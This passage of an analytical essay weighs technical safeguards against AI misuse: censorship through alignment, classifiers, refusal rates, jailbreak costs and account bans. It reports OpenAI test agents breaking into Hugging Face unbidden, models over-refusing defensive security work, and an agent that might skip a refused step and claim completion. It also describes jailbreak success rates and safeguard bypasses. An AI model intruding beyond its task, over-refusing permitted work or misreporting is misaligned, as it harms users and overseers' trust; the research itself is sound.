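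In the United States, the First Amendment protects peaceful criticism of the government, so a law-following agent would have good reason to refuse the official if it knew the ministry meant to punish people for such criticism. But the official might call the request a criminal investigation, and the agent would then need a way to settle a disputed legal question. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. They see difficulties with this, since many of the rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court. The prediction would also have to ignore some of the things that affect real rulings, such as bribery of judges.

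In a country where criticising the government is a crime, the official's order may be legal, and a law-following agent would then compile the list. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes requires immoral acts. They also quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who remarked that Kim Jong-un could use perfect alignment techniques to train AI systems that help him crush dissidents. Adding a duty to obey North Korean law would not help those dissidents, because Kim's government makes the law. Law-following AI helps people most where the law already restrains officials. There it could restore some of the protection that a reluctant clerk provides.

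Designers of law-following agents would still have a good deal of discretion. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an agent should have to follow, since requiring all of them might be too burdensome. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises further problems that critics raised at the meeting. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, so designers must decide how strictly an agent should obey. They must also decide whether it should interpret a law by its text or by its purpose.

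Retraining could remove the constraint. To guard against this, *Law-Following AI* proposes that agents pass a test before governments deploy them in sensitive roles, and suggests computer chips that would run only certified agents. Both measures depend on an inspector whom the ministry cannot overrule. If the ministry appoints the inspector, it can choose one who will certify an agent that compiles the list.

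### The dual use of alignment methods

The first premise is too strong, because a developer can build a system that consistently refuses some of its users' purposes. Such a system still serves the purposes of whoever trained it, and other people can use the same training methods. Bai and colleagues, who invented constitutional AI, acknowledge in a passage quoted by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", because it lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend. A developer can write into a model's principles that it should avoid helping with violence, and a ministry can write that it should protect the state from its critics.

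Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and companies are already using alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They describe the methods as tools that can serve any purpose and sort them by the stage at which they act. Filtering the data a model first learns from takes the most money and expertise and has the deepest effect, since a model cannot repeat facts it never encountered unless someone supplies them later. Training the model afterwards on preferred answers costs less but is easier for others to undo. Hidden instructions and output filters, which act while the model is running, are cheap and quick to change, but they don't change what the model has learned.

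China provides examples at each stage. Developers there filter politically sensitive material out of training data. According to reports cited by Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of President Xi with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Technically, these measures work the same way as those that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb. A model trained under such rules might compile the official's list but refuse to tell a dissident how to stay off it.

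Private owners can do this too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann attribute the shift to changes in the chatbot's hidden instructions. Some of the changes had effects well beyond politics as Musk described it, including answers that praised Hitler.

The ministry's options depend on its access to the model. Anyone who can type a request can try to reword it. Retraining a model requires its weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Representation engineering, which makes a model more or less honest or helpful by altering the patterns of activity inside it as it runs, requires access to the model's internal workings. An open-weight or stolen model gives the ministry all three options, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that removing refusals by fine-tuning is cheap. If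 the model is closed, a company's refusal can protect the dissidents as long as the company controls the weights and the state does not force it to change them. Ball and Hackemann think states can apply this pressure through legislation or by making obedience a condition of access to a large market.

Despite these dangers, neither pair of authors calls for an end to alignment research. Ball and Hackemann point out that without safeguards, criminals and terrorists would find it easier to get help from AI, and that misalignment will do more damage as systems act with less supervision. They also discuss other means of censorship that governments have, such as banning foreign models outright. A ban is visible to everyone, though, whereas people who use a model with a slight political bias may never notice it.

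Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope that research on robustness might reduce the tradeoff. A robust model behaves as its developer intended even when requests are unusual or deliberately misleading, so the official could not talk it out of a refusal. They see no direct path from this research to catastrophic misuse, because it makes a model's existing behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to steer it. This seems too optimistic, at least for censorship, because dissidents could not talk the ministry's own chatbot out of its refusals either if it were perfectly robust. Ball and Hackemann observe that more accurate filters also make censorship more effective, and they discuss the view that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, are a kind of insurance for people living under repressive governments.

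## Why a model often cannot tell harmful use from legitimate use

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it as harmful. The third premise of the argument against technical fixes is that a model often cannot do this, because the harm depends on facts outside the request, such as who is asking and why.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that a model often cannot tell harmful use from legitimate use. They thought developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but their argument concerned misuse that needs no jailbreak, because the user asks only for things the developer wants the model to provide.

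### Ordinary requests with harmful purposes

Narayanan and Kapoor's simplest example is phishing. In their small tests, language models could use public information about a person to write that person a persuasive phishing email. Such an email might be an ordinary deadline reminder that is dangerous only because of an attachment the model never sees. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

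They make a similar argument about biological weapons. An attacker would ask a chatbot questions while obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, but most of these questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and a student or a vaccine researcher might ask them too. To be sure of never helping the attacker, a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

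Even a model that never produced a false statement could help spread disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story about someone who died after a vaccination, then post it with a hint that the vaccine was to blame.

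A more intelligent model would not necessarily do better. A human copywriter who was anonymously asked to write a deadline reminder could not tell a fraudster from a project manager either. Human employees usually have the advantage of knowing something about who the customer is and what happens to the work afterwards.

Developers could instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that it would not have to judge anyone's purpose. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that this would not work, just as nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison. According to the essay, murderous doctors are rare because their long training instils an ethical code along with the skill. People who get expert advice from a chatbot may have had no such training, so access to the knowledge is weaker evidence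 of good character in them than in doctors.

### The biology example in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that the information a bioterrorist would want from a model was already easy to find on the internet. That claim is out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The company's assessments found that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

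Their related claim, that the physical work is the hard part, still has defenders. point.free's blog post *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* points out that small changes in temperature, acidity or contamination can ruin biological material, and that a chatbot's good answers do nothing to prevent this. The difficulty is real, but operational support could reduce some of it. Anthropic's announcement gives no measure of how much laboratory experience the model can replace.

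The third premise depends most on the claim that dangerous and ordinary questions look alike, which has held up better. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as this kind of research.

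The company responded by launching Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, which was almost exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor had said certainty would require. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each exchange, caught these queries and passed them to a less capable model. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic exam questions to Fable 5, which blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. The test was small, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar result from the testing company Vals AI, which reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

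In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut blocked biology queries by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results then got through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for their research.

Anthropic was willing to turn away honest users because they still got an answer from another model, while a single success by a bioterrorist could be catastrophic. A blanket refusal can prevent some misuse without distinguishing honest users from malicious ones. If a system cannot determine a user's purpose, it cannot refuse selectively, and the developer has to decide whether preventing the misuse justifies refusing everyone.

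### Cases where the request is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule that harm depends on context. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model needs no context to refuse to produce them. The same goes for long passages of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The essay originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They now treat these images as an example of the rule. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, because the public would lose much less from that than from models refusing to write emails.

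Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of the proposal for law-following AI, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He argues that finding the best place for a measure takes skill and care, and that blanket statements ruling out one of these places do not help. Since Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions and say that training models to refuse has some use, the two sides differ mainly over how many exceptions there are and how much they matter. The biology case favours O'Keefe, because the harm is so severe that even a crude measure in or around the model can be worthwhile.

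Safety engineers have met the same question with physical machines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance. A car industry standard lets engineers assess a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice, even for an electric motor, because the engineers have to analyse every way a carmaker might use it. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

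Refusal is easiest to test on the exceptions, requests that are harmful in themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context plays a large role. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model handles requests that are harmful in themselves well, but weak evidence that it would do the same with Narayanan and Kapoor's examples.

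### How much a warning proves

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, makes the argument more exact. It can be written in terms of odds:

P(malicious | request) / P(honest | request) = [P(request | malicious) / P(request | honest)] × [P(malicious) / P(honest)]

The last fraction is the odds that a user is malicious before anyone looks at the request. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how often malicious users send such a request divided by how often honest users do. Multiplying the two gives the odds after looking at the request.

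Suppose malicious users are exactly as likely as honest ones to ask for a friendly reminder about a deadline. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the request does not change the odds that the user is malicious. If the same is true of all the other information available to a classifier, no classifier can help, because any rule it applies will flag the same share of both groups. At the other extreme, honest users almost never ask for sexual images of children, so the likelihood ratio is enormous and the request alone is enough to identify misuse. Most requests about software flaws or viruses fall somewhere between.

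A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a million people each send one request, and 1 in 1,000 of those requests is malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will flag 950 of the 1,000 malicious requests and 19,980 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 950 of the 20,930 flags, or about 4.5%, are right.

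The provider can do much better by looking for a second sign of malice in the same account, such as in the user's requests from the week before. Suppose this second signal has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, meaning that honest users who set off one signal are no more likely than other honest users to set off the other, and the same is true of malicious users. If the provider acts only when both signals fire, it will flag about 903 malicious accounts and about 400 honest ones, so about 69% of its flags will be right. It will also miss about 98 malicious accounts, up from 50.

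The improvement depends heavily on the two signals being independent. An honest security researcher may set off both because the job involves asking about attacks. If half of the honest users who set off the first signal also set off the second, the provider will flag 9,990 honest accounts, and only about 8% of its flags will be right.

| When the provider flags an account | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
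|---|---|---|---|
| One signal fires | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Two independent signals fire | about 903 | about 400 | 69% |
| Two signals fire, and half of honest users who set off the first also set off the second | about 903 | 9,990 | 8% |

Malicious users can also prevent a provider from combining signals by spreading their work across several accounts or providers. Each provider then sees only part of the work and may have just one weak signal.

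Whether 4.5% is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag and how much harm the malicious users could do. With one signal, the provider wrongly stops about 21 honest requests for every malicious one. That would be a poor result if the malicious users wanted help with spam and the provider closed every flagged account. It could be a very good result if the malicious users wanted to make a pathogen and flagged honest users still got an answer, only from a weaker model.

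Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin", and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### What an agent's work reveals about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote when people mostly used language models by asking questions. A chatbot user could get an answer and use it elsewhere. By 2026 many users were giving agents whole jobs, which gave the provider far more evidence about what they wanted. This is probably the best reply to the third premise.

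According to an article in CTech, an Israeli business publication, defensive cybersecurity work can look almost identical to an attack without its context. The difference often lies in who issues a command, which system they control and what authority they have. A single question reveals little of this. An agent's task reveals more, because the agent needs details of which system to work on and how to get into it, and it produces a record of every step. One agent might log in with a hospital's own administrator account, repair a flaw and write a report for the IT department. Another might get in through the flaw, copy the patient records to an outside computer and delete the logs. Some of their commands could be identical, but their full records would be easy to tell apart.

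A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much such a record can contain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines in July 2026, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. From a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face worked out the order of the attack, identified the credentials the agents had touched, and separated the real damage from decoys.

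The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their cybersecurity skills. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was misalignment rather than misuse. But a criminal who gave agents the same job would leave a similar record of activity with the company running the model.

A record of activity is useful only if someone checks it in time. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were inside Hugging Face's source code repositories on 13 July. OpenAI's first alert came six days later, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity on the company's own systems, and the company took another day to find the connection with Hugging Face. The incident shows that a company can overlook abundant evidence of an attack, but it is not a fair test of how OpenAI monitors its customers, since at least some of the agents were running without the classifiers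 that check commercial use.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this reply in a footnote. They argue that an account is much easier to judge than a query, because an account may have made hundreds of queries and because investigators can sometimes use a past attack as evidence of intent. They counted monitoring accounts in this way as a possible safety advantage of closed models. Agents increase that advantage, because each job can supply many more signals than a conversation.

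Even a full record of a user's activity may not show whether the user had permission. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and find the weaknesses before criminals do. A good tester deliberately does what an intruder would do, so the records of their work may be identical, and only the owner's permission makes the tester's work legitimate. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic classifies penetration testing as "high-risk dual use". The company expects to block such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Limiting access in this way depends more on identity checks than on classifiers.

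Attackers can also limit what the provider sees by keeping the most revealing steps off a hosted model or by switching to an open-weight one. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that state-sponsored groups banned by the leading providers moved to models they ran themselves. Agent records are therefore likely to expose careless and inexperienced attackers more often than skilled ones.

Honest users have reasons for privacy too, so a provider cannot treat secrecy as a sign of guilt. When Hugging Face ran its own model, neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems, which the company counted as a benefit. *AI Increasingly Refuses to Help with Cybersecurity* (title translated), a 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, notes that an unknown software flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. If news of the flaw leaks, criminals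 can exploit it before it is fixed.

### The cost of refusing honest users

Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system without access to the context of a request will refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones. Cybersecurity teams complained loudly about wrongful refusals in 2026, partly because their work requires them to handle attackers' tools.

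Hugging Face had this problem during the July break-in. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse the log, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models they tried first as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face concluded that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

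Anthropic did not intend to block this kind of work. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, it lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it among the benign uses that its classifiers should allow, but warns that some benign requests will fall within the safety margin. Shortly before the break-in, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to stop a way round the safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. It acknowledged that this classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

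Developers who are not security specialists met the same obstacle. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. The agent found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several working days, sending a copy of his identity document and giving up any special limits on how long Anthropic kept his data. He complained that criminals use models without safeguards.

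Some security work involves building an attack. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. After repairing it, engineers rerun the attack to check the repair. A model that finds flaws but won't help exploit them may therefore leave its user with a list of suspected flaws and no way to decide which to deal with first.

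People have complained about wrongful refusals more often than researchers have measured them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study, used 2,390 requests from a United States competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Since the students were all defending systems with permission, every refusal was a mistake. The three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 at 6.6%.

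The models refused most often on some of the most urgent tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused none of the requests about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

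The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defenders, and 11.6% of requests that didn't. The requests claiming permission might have been riskier to begin with, so Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused ones to remove the claim. The refusal rate for all the requests that had originally claimed permission then fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused some of the refusals.

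Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failure to take authorisation into account, but Bayes' rule may partly justify the models' behaviour. Anyone can type a claim of permission, and an attacker who expects a refusal has more reason to do so than a student who has never thought about being refused. If attackers make the claim more often than honest users do, its likelihood ratio is above 1, and a well-calibrated model should become more suspicious. Permission can count in an honest user's favour only if it comes in a form that attackers cannot easily copy, such as a credential the provider has checked.

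The study is a limited guide to current systems. All three models date from 2024. The researchers counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer than 12.2%. They also had no malicious requests to compare with, so they could measure how often the models refused defenders but not how many attacks the refusals might have prevented. There is less evidence on newer models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 at launch handed about 8% of the tasks in its general test of ability to a weaker model, but most of those tasks were science questions. On its support page for Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, Anthropic still promises fewer false positives in future.

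Campbell and colleagues expect wrongful refusals to do more damage as agents take over defensive work. A person who is refused can reword the request or do the job by hand. An agent responding to a break-in at night may skip the step the model refused and report that it has finished, leaving the system exposed.

Bianco, who works for the security company Cisco Talos, calls the lost time a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have another model ready. Hugging Face gives similar advice, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face could switch quickly because it works with open-weight models every day and had the computers to run one, but a hospital responding to a break-in might have neither the experience nor the computers.

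## What safeguards prevent, and whom they do not reach

Wrongful refusals are worth accepting only if safeguards also prevent a good deal of misuse. To prevent it, developers remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, check requests and answers with classifiers, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. Some of these measures did well in tests during 2025 and 2026. The fourth premise of the argument against technical fixes is that safeguards constrain only the people who use systems that have them.

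### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Most safeguards become ineffective once a developer publishes a model's weights. Gaps in what the model learned are harder to undo, because someone has to train it on the missing material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long such gaps last. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged any that contained at least two. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier re-examined the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and restored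 those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The researchers asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than random guessing, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the kind of scientific text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added protection only after the main training.

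O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much retraining in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training data might be harder to obtain than computing power, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous text would be harder to collect. That cost might stop a lone amateur but would not stop a government.

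A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied by a user. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such a passage could often use it without the model's help. That is less reassuring when the model can explain a paper that its user would not understand. The filtered models resisted this better when they were also trained with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, and a leading model might not keep the same gaps in its knowledge.

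Filtering seems to work better on some abilities than on others. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

Hacking ability would probably be harder to filter out, because it requires general programming skill as well as precise knowledge. Mythos Preview became good at attacking software through general progress in coding and reasoning, and a developer could not remove those abilities without ruining the product.

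### Refusals and classifiers

Developers use adversarial training to make refusals harder to bypass. They invent jailbreaks, try them on the model, and train it to refuse the ones that worked. This protects mainly against attacks that somebody has already thought of, so developers and attackers must keep responding to each other. Bengio and colleagues cite a project in which members of the public contributed more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

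Refusals stop many people who simply ask for something harmful, but they are much less effective against people who prepare jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in a test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model protected only by its training. When Anthropic added classifiers, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

Anthropic builds these classifiers from a written list of rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals that an international treaty restricts most tightly. The company uses the rules to generate artificial examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and trains the classifiers on them. The first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

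*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced the system's compute use and made it harder to beat. The first version checked requests and answers separately. The new one reads them together, because an answer may look innocent without the question. It also works in two stages. A check that uses very little compute screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead only to a second look.

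The cheap check is a probe, a formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while processing the conversation. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability *p* that the exchange is harmful as

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

Here ψ is a list of the model's internal values at the latest token, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers set *w* and *b* by training the probe on examples with known labels. If certain internal values tend to be high when a conversation turns to nerve agents, the probe learns to give those values large weights. During training, they averaged the sum w·ψ + b over a run of neighbouring tokens so that the probe would not flag a harmless conversation because of one odd word.

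Anthropic tested each version by having people try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table below, a universal jailbreak is an attack that did this for all eight.

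| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system. It refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month's trial on real traffic, and it added about 1% to computing costs. These are large improvements for honest users and for the company's budget.

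The evidence that the final system is harder to break is less certain, because the counts are so small. If it had been as vulnerable as the oldest system, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. Assuming the finds were independent, the chance of finding one or none would then be about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but outside experts later did, with great effort and automated tools. The table's last column therefore shows how hard universal jailbreaks were to find, and a zero in it does not prove that none exist.

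In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged current risk management techniques overall to be "improving but insufficient". Attacks on safeguards succeeded less often than before but still at a high rate, and developers could not fully prevent their systems from giving even well-known kinds of criminal instructions. They also noted how little evidence there is on how well safeguards work outside tests, partly because companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Their judgement covers the whole industry, though a few companies have done considerably better than the rest.

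### Monitoring and banning accounts

Account monitoring can catch misuse that refusals and classifiers let through. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 recorded actions to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

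About 69% of the accounts had used Anthropic's models to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used them for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Investigators have traditionally taken technical skill and the number of techniques used as signs of a dangerous attacker, but both were poor predictors of the rest of the score. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to detect the behaviour of the riskiest accounts, so monitoring also strengthens its other safeguards.

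An account ban can still come after much of the damage is done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian espionage campaign and several thefts by criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic disrupted each operation it describes, but an investigator who needs a day to understand an account's activity would be too late to stop an attack that fast.

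A ban blocks an account, but one person or company can have many. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the largest case Anthropic has measured of illicit distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers to copy some of that model's abilities. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and, at the peak, exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Anthropic's models. In another case, criminals carried out attacks for about three weeks using one victim's access, so the account was in an innocent company's name.

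### What a company's record of misuse can show

Anthropic's September 2026 report found no misuse of its most capable and best protected models, the Fable and Mythos class, except for one case of illicit distillation. The other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

The safeguards on the newer models may well have kept attackers away, but attackers also had less opportunity to use these models. Fable 5 reached the public only in June 2026, more than halfway through the period, and Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough. Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected, so any attacker who got past the safeguards unnoticed would be missing from the record.

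Undetected cases also make trends hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Better detection alone could produce this rise. Suppose that throughout the year half of malicious users were low risk and half were medium risk or higher. If Anthropic at first caught 40% of the low-risk users and 20% of the higher-risk users, the higher-risk group would make up 33% of the accounts it caught. If it later caught 51% of the higher-risk users and still caught 40% of the low-risk users, that share would rise to 56%.

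Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also note that users were asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, which suggests a real change in behaviour, but the company may also have become better at noticing those requests. The researchers chose the 832 accounts from those the company had banned because these had enough detail to classify. Anthropic likewise describes its September cases as the most notable and novel ones, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Neither publication therefore shows how common misuse is, or what share of attempts the safeguards stop.

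The records are much better evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen. CyberScoop describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, including undergraduates at a Chinese university, who used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock. One of their projects produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The safeguards on the models they used did not prevent this.

The same records also count somewhat against the fourth premise, or at least against the idea that anyone who wants to do harm can easily switch to another model. Open-weight models without monitoring were available throughout the period, yet these people used Anthropic's models and risked a ban. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some users may not have known about the alternatives, and others presumably thought a better tool was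 worth the risk.

### Why protection depends on the weakest provider

An attacker does not need the best model, only one that can do the job. If several can, the sensible choice is whichever gives harmful help at the lowest cost. Let *aᵢ* be the ability of model *i* at the attacker's task, and *cᵢ* the cost of getting the model to help. If the task requires ability *a*, the cost that protects everyone else is

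P(a) = min { cᵢ : aᵢ ≥ a }

P(a) is the lowest cost among the models that are capable enough, so it stays the same when a company strengthens the safeguards on a model that was not the cheapest choice.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a July 2026 test that ran the same automated attacks against four leading models. The researchers estimated how much an attacker using their tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the researchers estimated that breaking either would cost more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all the domains tested, and $24 in cybersecurity alone.

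For a task that all four models can do, P(a) is therefore about $58. Anthropic could make Fable 5 ten times harder to break, and the cost to the attacker would still be $58. If Grok's developer matched Anthropic's safeguards, the cost would rise only to that of breaking Gemini, which is under $300. But if neither Grok nor Gemini can do the task, the cost rises to $14,000. So a company's safeguards matter most for the abilities that its competitors' models lack.

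The formula leaves out the attacker's patience and fear of getting caught. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will try several others, and may give up, settle for something less harmful, or attract the attention of security staff along the way. Each well-protected model makes these outcomes a little more likely, even if a poorly protected one remains available.

The dollar figures are also only rough measures of security. They are based on a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a model that passed might fail against others. Researchers at Amazon had already found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before this test. But the gap between $58 and $14,000 is so wide that moderate errors in either figure would not change the main result.

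The test also shows how much determined developers can achieve. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked for a decade on making AI systems resist attack. Until recently he was fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against malicious users, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard. FAR.AI now argues that all the weaknesses it found are of known types and that other companies already defend against each one. If so, the weakest closed models could catch up without a scientific breakthrough, but the problem of models whose weights anyone can download would remain.

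### How far open-weight models lag behind

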